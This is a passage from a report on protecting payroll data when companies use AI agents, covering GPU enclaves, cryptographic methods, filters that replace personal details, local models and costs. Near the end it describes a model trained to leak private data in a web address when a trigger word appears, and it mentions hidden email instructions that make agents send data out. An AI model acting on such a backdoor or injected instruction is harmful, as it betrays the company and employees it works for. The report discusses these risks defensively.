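| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5, 72B | One B200, adapted software | 1.2% (median) | Not reported |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | Eight B200s, adapted software | About 3% | Not reported |

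(The letter B stands for billions of parameters.)

Asad and Grunseid traced the large losses to communication between the processor and the GPU. The processor sends the GPU many small instructions, and encryption makes each one take about 12 microseconds longer. Standard software needs about 185 of them for every step in which the model adds a token to each answer, which predicts a delay of

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

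per step. In a test with a 9B model, the step lengthened from 4.51 to 6.79 ms, almost exactly as predicted. Software can bundle the instructions and copy finished tokens back in the background so that the GPU doesn't have to wait. With both changes, the loss on a single GPU nearly disappears.

This may also explain why the H100 tests conflict. Biderman and colleagues found that the loss grew considerably when the server handled 32 or more requests at once, while Chrapek and colleagues found that it shrank as the number of simultaneous requests rose. The teams used different serving software.

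A model too large for one GPU also needs encrypted traffic between GPUs, which reduces throughput, and better software cannot eliminate this loss. The loss is largest for requests with long inputs and short answers, such as when an agent submits a whole page and gets back one click. With 1,024 tokens of input, the MiniMax model lost 14.4% of its throughput when it wrote 256 tokens and 1.1% when it wrote 2,048. In a test with 32,000 tokens of input and 256 of output, MiniMax lost 14.5%, but a 397B Qwen model whose work the researchers had divided among the GPUs differently lost only 1.9%. A payroll agent's provider should therefore expect a loss between 2% and 15%, although no test covers a request as long as the last one in the earlier example, which had 162,000 tokens.

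Attestation adds a delay at the start, which Biderman and colleagues put at 2–6 seconds per chat. The client can reuse a token until it expires. For N requests with one token, *OpenPcc* gives an average delay per request of

1.53 + 2,032/N

milliseconds. If the agent completes all 20 steps within the token's five minutes, attestation adds about 103 ms to each. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system with its own attestation software, slowed Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 no further than the confidential mode itself did.

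A small company might not need a protected GPU. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that running Llama 2 7B on one could cost up to twice as much per token as running it on a protected Intel processor. The processor's cost advantage disappeared when the server handled 128 requests at once or when inputs were longer, so an agent that reads long pages would probably not save money this way. The 70B model did not fit in one processor's memory, and when it ran across two, it produced text more slowly than people read.

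### Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation

Two cryptographic methods hide the page without relying on a trusted chip. One is homomorphic encryption, in which the server computes on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the client can decrypt. For example, the server can add an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 3 to get an encrypted 5 without learning any of the three numbers.

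Each such calculation takes far more work than ordinary arithmetic. Chrapek and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 10,000 times. According to *OpenPcc*, a system called THOR generates about 0.2 tokens per second on a GPU, compared with 88 for a single user of OpenPcc. At THOR's speed, an agent would need more than four minutes to write a 50-token instruction. Twenty such steps would take 83 minutes, not counting the time to read the pages.

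Multi-party computation splits each secret number into shares and sends them to servers run by different companies. The client could split the number 7 into 52 and −45, and neither share alone reveals it. Each server can add its own shares without contacting the others, but the servers have to exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers, and running a language model requires an enormous number of these multiplications. If the companies pool their shares, they can read the client's data.

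Chrapek and colleagues consider multi-party computation about as impractical for language models as homomorphic encryption. SPRINT, a recent system that combines multi-party computation with deliberately added random noise, also requires its operator to retrain the model first. A company that wants answers within seconds from an unmodified large model has to rely on enclaves.

### Where the protection ends

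Enclaves shift trust from the provider to the chip makers. Biderman and colleagues assume that the cloud company may be hostile, but they trust NVIDIA, which made their GPU, AMD, which made their processor, and the firmware on both chips. A manufacturer worried about US court orders would still depend on US companies, because NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are all American. Forcing a chip maker to sign a false report would be much more drastic than demanding stored chats, and there is no public evidence that any government has done so.

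People with physical access to the server are a more practical concern. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory modules could defeat the protection of Intel and AMD processors. One attack, TEE.fail, recovered keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an operator could make an unprotected machine pass for an enclave and read whatever clients sent to it. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise.

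The data centre's operator has the easiest physical access to the servers, even though enclaves are supposed to remove the need to trust the operator. The building's location still matters somewhat, because a government could seize a server or send technicians to it. Google includes guarded buildings among its protections, and Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in its system.

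Sources disagree about whether the H100's own memory is encrypted. *OpenPcc* describes it as encrypted, as do Biderman and colleagues, but Chrapek and colleagues say that it isn't, and that NVIDIA added memory encryption only in the next generation. Chrapek and colleagues are more specific about the hardware. If they are right, the H100 keeps out other software but offers less protection against someone with laboratory equipment.

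Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe, as the SGLang flaw at NEAR AI illustrates. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may also start an old enclave with publicly known flaws if the operator has not revoked that enclave's access to the decryption keys. OpenPcc's client accepts processors with outdated security updates, which makes the prototype easier to run but weakens the attestation check.

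Designers can limit the damage from such flaws. Apple handles each request's incoming network data in a separate process, regularly restarts the shared software that runs the model, and keeps the attested keys in another virtual machine. OpenPcc removes remote logins and command lines, so administrators have no ordinary way to access the server.

An enclave around the model does not hide traffic patterns or protect the remote browsers, web searches and outside tools that an agent may use. Operators' logs can also leak data, so Google by default blocks data from leaving its protected servers, including through monitoring tools and memory dumps from crashes. *OpenPcc* excludes prompt injection from its scope because an enclave still runs a model that injected instructions have manipulated.

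### Looking for misuse without reading prompts

If an enclave works as intended, the provider's staff cannot read prompts to look for misuse. This conflicts with Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggested that customers should be able to confirm that the enclave uses their data only for inference and keeps no copy that anyone could open later. A service can satisfy both the storage rule and this suggestion only if monitoring happens inside an enclave or under the customer's control.

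The provider could run the misuse classifier in the enclave and release only its verdict, such as "possible cyberattack". The customer could check that the program releases nothing else. Publishing the classifier would help attackers test their prompts against it, but the provider could publish only the surrounding program and load the classifier's parameters in encrypted form, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose for the main model. Customers could then verify how much the classifier can reveal, but not what it detects.

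This works less well for misuse that is visible only across many requests. However, an enclave could search the customer-held records in OpenAI's and Anthropic's new designs without showing the text to anyone. Google uses enclaves to produce anonymous statistics about how people use its service. These can show that some kind of request is becoming more common, but they cannot identify a customer whose login has been stolen.

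### What a business can use in December 2026

The manufacturer cannot simply buy any of the leading closed models in this form. Apple's system serves Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple devices. Google's system serves Gemini, but TechInformed lists the system's first uses as suggestions on the Pixel 10 phone and summaries in a recording app. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to sell its leading models as a hosted service running in an enclave that customers can verify.

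A business can use open-weight models in an enclave, either through a specialised host such as NEAR AI or on rented machines. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced protected machines with recent NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud. In June, these machines were in preview in every region that offers the ordinary version. Google also released software that keeps prompts encrypted until they are inside the enclave. For a related product, customers can have Intel, rather than Google, check the attestation, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the certificate company DigiCert also provides independent attestation.

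If the manufacturer rents such a machine and installs the model itself, no model provider receives the payroll page. The manufacturer knows the right fingerprint because it built the software. It has to trust the chip makers but not Google's administrators, and it is responsible for fixing flaws like the one in SGLang.

An attestation report identifies the chip and the software but normally not the country, so the manufacturer would still need the cloud company's commitment about the region. Apple's customers know less about location, because the Google Cloud regions that Apple uses were still undisclosed in July, according to InfoQ. A developer asked on Apple's developer forum, in a post titled *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, whether business users could rely on any documented data residency.

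No European regulator appears to have said how attested processing affects the duties on transfers. The manufacturer could argue that an enclave in Ohio is the kind of later technology the EDPB left room for in 2021, because nobody in the United States can read the page. A regulator might reply that the EDPB accepted the encrypted backup because of who held the keys, whereas the enclave's keys are in a chip in Ohio.

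Even if the regulator accepted the enclave, sending data to it would probably still count as a transfer. The EDPB treated encryption as a safeguard for sending the backup abroad, not as a reason to ignore Chapter V. The enclave's operator could cite *EDPS v SRB* to argue that data it cannot read is not personal data for it, but no court has ruled on that argument for an enclave. Until one does, the manufacturer should keep its standard clauses or other transfer route and describe the enclave in its assessment as an additional safeguard.

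## Sending less, or running the model locally

An enclave protects a page that the manufacturer sends in full. The manufacturer can instead remove sensitive details before sending the page. It can also have a model on its own machines read the page and ask a remote model only general questions, or it can use no remote model.

### Replacing names and numbers

A filter on the clerk's laptop can check each page before the agent's software sends it, and replace sensitive values with placeholders. This is an invented entry from the HR portal:

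| Field | On the clerk's screen | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Jana Keller | NAME-1 |
| Personnel number | 40213 | ID-1 |
| Job | Toolmaker, night shift | Toolmaker, night shift |
| Absent | 1–28 February | DATE-1 to DATE-2 |
| Monthly pay | €3,600 | AMOUNT-1 |
| Message | "My back has gone again, Murat can cover" | "My back has gone again, Murat can cover" |

The key, a list that matches each placeholder to its value, stays on the laptop. If the model returns an instruction to type AMOUNT-1 into the spreadsheet, the software looks up the placeholder and types 3,600. The filter then has to detect and replace that figure again, because the agent next sends the model the updated spreadsheet.

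Placeholders can hide information the task needs. A model that receives only DATE-1 and DATE-2 cannot count the days towards the six weeks of sick pay. The manufacturer could have ordinary software on the laptop count them, or it could leave the dates readable, which makes the employee easier to identify. In either case, the coded page remains personal data for the manufacturer, which holds the key.

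### What filters miss

The filter in the example missed the message because "my back has gone again" has no fixed format, unlike a personnel number. Finding such details takes a program that can interpret language. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that runs on the user's own machine, to search the text in a page's code for private details. PrivWeb deletes these details before the agent receives the page, unless the user allows access. It pauses the agent to ask the user about financial details, ID numbers, online identities and email addresses. It ranks health information as less sensitive and only displays a notice, but many payroll departments would need health information ranked as more sensitive.

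To test detection, the researchers had web agents carry out 100 tasks with real accounts, and people marked 2,189 private details in the recordings. Qwen3-8B averaged 75.4% accuracy, so up to a quarter of the details could have reached the provider. It scored 100% for health information but 75% for names and 63% for affiliations, such as employers. A version with half as many parameters averaged 58.9%. Checking a page took Qwen3-8B 6.4 seconds, which would add more than two minutes to a 20-step task.

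Screenshots are harder to filter because the software first has to recognise the text in the image. It may treat an address that runs over two lines as two unrelated pieces, and a filter that looks for the complete address then misses both. Abbreviations cause the same problem, since "Industriestr. 12" does not match "Industriestraße 12".

*PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) describes a filter that joins the pieces of a sensitive value, replaces the whole value with a placeholder, and uses the same placeholder for later abbreviations. In tests on addresses with missing parts, abbreviations, changed word order and line breaks, the filter found 90% of the English addresses and 96% of the Chinese ones in full, compared with 34% and 10% for an earlier placeholder system.

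They also gave two language models the filtered instructions and screenshots from five consecutive steps and asked them to recover the private values. The models recovered 21–22% of the values in English and 12–14% in Chinese, compared with 33–35% and 70–72% with the earlier system. The placeholders revealed a little information because they show the type of value they replace and sometimes its length. With placeholders, one of the models recovered 2.6% of the values that had stayed hidden when the filter blanked them out instead.

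PrivacyGuard would probably do worse on the payroll page. It looks for names, phone numbers, email addresses, organisations, postal addresses and certain numbers, so it would leave "slipped disc" readable. Yuan and Li also did not test it in German.

A filter that caught every name and number would still let through combinations of facts that identify someone, as with the toolmaker who was away for all of February. *PrivMeSA* (2026) describes a system for medical questions that assesses everything it sends during a case together, because two messages that are harmless separately may identify a patient when combined. The manufacturer's filter could likewise count how many employees match the facts it has already sent (six toolmakers, say, two of whom work nights) and hold back the next fact, such as the dates of absence, if the number gets too low. The count would be too high if the provider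 already knew something else about the employee.

*CAPED* (2026) uses the task and the screen to decide which elements the agent needs to see. If the clerk asks about one employee, a filter of this kind could leave that employee's row readable and cover the other 39.

### What filtering costs in task success

An agent that cannot see part of the page makes more mistakes. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) reports that masking private information in every screenshot lowered the agent's success rate in experiments, even when the agent could see the private information that the task required.

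Replacing values with placeholders seems to reduce task success less than blanking them out. Yuan and Li ran 138 phone tasks with four models, and the placeholder filter changed the success rate by between −3.6 and +2.2 percentage points. The gains are probably due to chance. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the agent completed 55.8% of tasks without a filter, 56.5% with placeholders and 50.0% with the values blanked out. The difference between placeholders and blanking could also be due to chance.

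The results were worse for tasks that depended on a hidden value, such as a phone number the agent had to enter. With placeholders, one model completed 17 of 30 such runs and another completed 20. There is no result for these runs without the filter, so it is unclear how many failures the filter caused. But a company could not accept a failure rate of a third or more in payroll, which depends on hidden values at almost every step.

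### Asking a remote model general questions

Dividing the work between two models avoids sending the page at all. A local model reads the page and queries a stronger remote model without passing on private details. For example, if the local model finds two periods of sick leave for the same toolmaker, it can send a question about how German law counts the six weeks when an illness returns, then apply the answer to the dates on the page.

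One way to send less private information originated with PAPILLON, a system Siyan and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its local model removes private details from the user's question, the remote model answers the rewritten question, and the local model adapts that answer to the original question. With an 8-billion-parameter local model, PAPILLON maintained answer quality for 85.5% of questions and leaked 7.5% of the private information, according to *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026). These figures are for single questions, but an agent may ask many in one task. In the AgBench tests, some sensitive items also reached the cloud when a local model led the work.

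Researchers have since extended the idea beyond names and addresses. *Need to Know* (2026) measures how many sensitive details remain in a question that does not need them. For example, a question about sick pay needs the length of the illness but not the diagnosis.

Even a question without any private details can reveal why someone is asking. If a local model sends the provider a question about how an employer can lawfully dismiss someone on long-term sick leave, the provider can guess what the manufacturer is considering. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) aims to hide this purpose as well.

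For calculations, the local model can disguise the whole problem. *ReCast* (2026) describes a method that changes the topic and the numbers, asks the remote model for a program, and runs that program locally on the real data. It extends this method from text to images and other media. Suppose an employee earns €3,600 a month and the six weeks of sick pay run out on day 10 of a 30-day month. The local model could ask for a program that calculates the rent of a tenant who pays €900 a month and moves out after 12 of 30 days. The program multiplies the monthly amount by the share of days:

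900 × 12/30 = 360

The local model then runs it with the real figures:

3,600 × 10/30 = 1,200

The provider doesn't learn the salary or that the question was about sick pay. However, the local model has to disguise the problem without changing its structure, or the program will calculate the wrong amount.

The two models can also write an answer together. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) combined a 3-billion-parameter local model that had the private data with a 70-billion-parameter cloud model. Together they answered 66.4% of questions correctly on a medical test, compared with 50.1% for the local model alone and 38.7% for the cloud model without the private data. On another test, cooperation raised accuracy from 65.9% to 85.3%. But the paper's audit found that private evidence leaks to the cloud during this exchange.

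A company can further reduce its exposure by querying remote models less often. PrivMeSA stores lessons from earlier consultations locally and checks them before asking a remote model again. The company could also send the remaining questions to a model in an enclave, for example through Stanford's encrypted protocol.

Splitting tasks between a local and a remote model works well for questions about rules and calculations. It is less useful for deciding where to click, because that depends on what is on the page, so the local model has to be good enough to operate the HR portal alone.

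### How much memory a local model needs

Memory largely determines whether a model can run on the clerk's laptop. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up

7 billion × 4 bits = 28 billion bits = 3.5 GB

Many models come with 16 bits per parameter. Compressing them to 4 usually costs a little accuracy.

The model also has to hold the keys and values it computes for every token of the context. In a model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads (parallel units that each store their own keys and values) of size 128, with 2 bytes per number, each token adds

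2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

The first 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore adds about 13 GB, nearly four times the size of the compressed model. The model and context together need 16.6 GB, too much for a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

Dropping old pages greatly reduces the memory a request needs. The last request in the earlier 20-step example had 162,000 tokens and would need 21 GB for keys and values. Keeping only the latest three pages cuts this to 26,000 tokens and 3.4 GB. The whole model then fits in about 7 GB, so the agent can run on an ordinary laptop. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for Microsoft's small computer-use models, which keep only the three most recent screenshots.

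A server in the manufacturer's own building can run larger models and serve many employees. All tasks share one copy of the model's parameters, but each active task needs its own keys and values. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, fifty simultaneous tasks of 26,000 tokens each would add 170 GB.

The best open-weight models need much more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists this Chinese model at 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 GB even at 4 bits each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists a Dell data centre server with NVIDIA B300 GPUs for the model's predecessor, which is the same size. A manufacturer without such a machine could rent the model from a hosting company such as Fireworks AI, but that company would then receive the payroll pages.

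### How far local models trail cloud models

No single current benchmark covers small computer-use models, the best large open-weight models and the leading cloud models. The table therefore combines three.

| Benchmark | Date | Small model | Large open-weight model | Leading cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | May 2026 | Fara-7B: 34.1%; Fara1.5-9B: 63.4%; Fara1.5-27B: 72.3% | No score | GPT-5.4: 83.4% |
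| OSWorld-Verified | August 2026 | EvoCUA-8B: 46.1% | Kimi K2.6: 73.1% | Claude Fable 5: 86.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | September 2026 | No score | Kimi K3: 58.3% | Claude Fable 5.1: 77.9% |

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. In Microsoft's tests, Fara1.5-9B completed nearly twice as many of them as Fara-7B, which Microsoft had released about half a year earlier. The 27-billion-parameter version came within 11 points of an agent based on GPT-5.4, which had generated much of its training data. On a second benchmark with less common tasks, the gap was 17 points (40.2% against 57.4%). Newer cloud models have since replaced GPT-5.4, so the current gap is probably larger.

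Results on public websites may not carry over to an HR portal, but Microsoft also trained Fara1.5 on six replicas of applications that normally require a login, such as email and calendars. Microsoft trained the models to ask the user before taking an irreversible step.

OSWorld 2.0 is closer to office work, with 108 desktop tasks, such as submitting a reimbursement claim, that take people a median of 1.6 hours. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), updated on 3 September, Kimi K3's partial-credit score was 19.6 points behind Claude Fable 5.1's. The gap is approximate because, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard, Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its run. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, ran Claude Opus 5 itself and measured 68.3%, 10 points above Kimi K3.

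Even the leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. With any of these models, the clerk would need to check the spreadsheet before the pay run.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) covers an older benchmark with shorter tasks, where Kimi K2.6 was 12.9 points behind Claude Fable 5. EvoCUA-8B had half as many steps per task as the other two, so its score may understate what it can do.

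The gap changes quickly. Kimi K2.6 scored 22.1% on OSWorld 2.0. Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced in July, scored 58.3%, although different teams may have run the two tests. Neither OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard has a score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters became available on 4 November.

The gap between open-weight and cloud models is easier to date for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading cloud model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A cloud model had first matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

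Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months and concludes that either kind of model can handle tasks of under eight hours. That estimate is based on the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and a payroll agent that fails half the time is of little use. The manufacturer would learn more by testing a local model on copies of its own forms, filled in for invented employees. Payroll involves the same few pages every month, so a weaker model may be good enough.

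### What still leaves the company

A local model sends nothing to a model provider, but the rest of the agent still communicates with outside systems. If the agent uses an HR portal hosted by another company, every page request goes to that company. As with a remote model, data can also leave through web searches, connectors and clicks, and hidden instructions in emails can cause the agent to send it out.

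The browser may also run on another company's servers. Microsoft tested Fara1.5 mainly with browsers hosted by Browserbase. If a company used the same setup for payroll work, Browserbase would receive its payroll pages.

Agent frameworks, model servers and operating systems may send usage statistics or crash reports to their makers. A crash report can include some of what was in memory, such as part of a payroll page. Administrators should turn these reports off, then check network traffic for any that are still being sent, because a setting may not cover every component.

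Software updates are mainly downloads, but they can change what data a program sends out. The Urban VPN Proxy extension began collecting chats after an automatic update, and an update to an agent's software could do the same. Model downloads can also include code, and one example on Kimi K3.1 Pro's page allows code from the model's repository to run on the user's machine. The page's instructions for vLLM, a program for running models on a server, do not include this permission.

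The manufacturer can contain most of these risks by running the model on a machine with no internet access. A separate program can carry out the agent's actions and connect only to the HR portal, the mailbox and the spreadsheet. Staff can download updates on another machine and test them before installing them.

### Costs and new duties

Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that 100 browser tasks with Claude Fable 5 cost $580.87, or $5.81 each. At that rate, a $5,000 workstation that runs a small model locally would pay for itself after about 860 tasks, which takes about four months at ten tasks per working day. This estimate leaves out electricity, maintenance and the tasks the smaller model gets wrong.

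It is much harder to recover the cost of a server for the largest models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The 20-step task with 1.72 million input tokens would cost about $3.44, or less with caching. To recover each $100,000 spent on a server, the manufacturer would have to avoid paying for about 29,000 such tasks, which would take a single clerk more than eleven years.

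Open-weight models are often cheaper to rent too. In some uses, they cost about a tenth as much as the leading closed models, according to a Hugging Face report cited in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). But one open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Failed tasks reduce the saving. On OSWorld 2.0, a full run cost about $708 with Kimi K2.6 and $2,750 with GPT-5.5, according to Steel.dev. Kimi K2.6 fully completed 5 of the 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 14, so each completed task cost about $142 and $196 respectively. Kimi K2.6 keeps a small advantage, but loses it if an employee has to sort out the 103 tasks it didn't fully complete.

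A company that runs its own model also takes over security work from the provider. It has to install security updates promptly, because model servers can have serious flaws, like the one in SGLang. It must decide who may use the model and who may administer it, because an administrator of the office server could read every page the payroll agent sends and might recognise the employees.

The company needs logs to investigate mistakes and intrusions, but logging every page creates another copy of the sick leave records. It could log the time, user, action and site, and keep page content only briefly. The company also has to watch for misuse itself, because no provider is checking for stolen logins.

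Whether running the model in-house makes the data safer depends on how well the company secures its systems. The thefts at Fireworks AI and the hosts in Dragos's test are good reasons to keep pages in-house. But DeepSeek left its own database open to the internet, and a manufacturer with one part-time administrator could make the same mistake. Running a small model on the clerk's laptop avoids part of this work, since the company has no shared server to protect.

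### Chinese weights and Chinese cloud services

A company can send its pages to Moonshot's service, or it can download the parameters of Moonshot's models, known as weights, and run the models itself. These options have very different consequences for confidentiality. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other organisations host and modify the model.

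If the manufacturer uses the cloud service, Moonshot receives the payroll pages. The manufacturer then has to find out where Moonshot processes and stores them, and who can read them, including for security monitoring like MiniMax's. If the data goes to China, the same transfer rules apply as for DeepSeek's hosted model.

If the manufacturer runs the weights on its own servers, Moonshot receives nothing by default. The weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection, but the software that runs them can, so the manufacturer should inspect any code that comes with a model.

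A developer could also train a model to behave badly in rare situations, for example by adding private data to a web address when a certain word appears. An agent using that model would do this with the clerk's access rights. This is possible with a model from any country and hard to rule out by testing. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined included the full description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The most practical protection is to limit the sites the agent can contact, which also helps against hidden instructions in emails.

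Some companies avoid Chinese model weights entirely, which leaves them with weaker models such as Amazon Ergo. They would also have to check what each model is based on. Microsoft, for example, built Fara1.5 on Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba.
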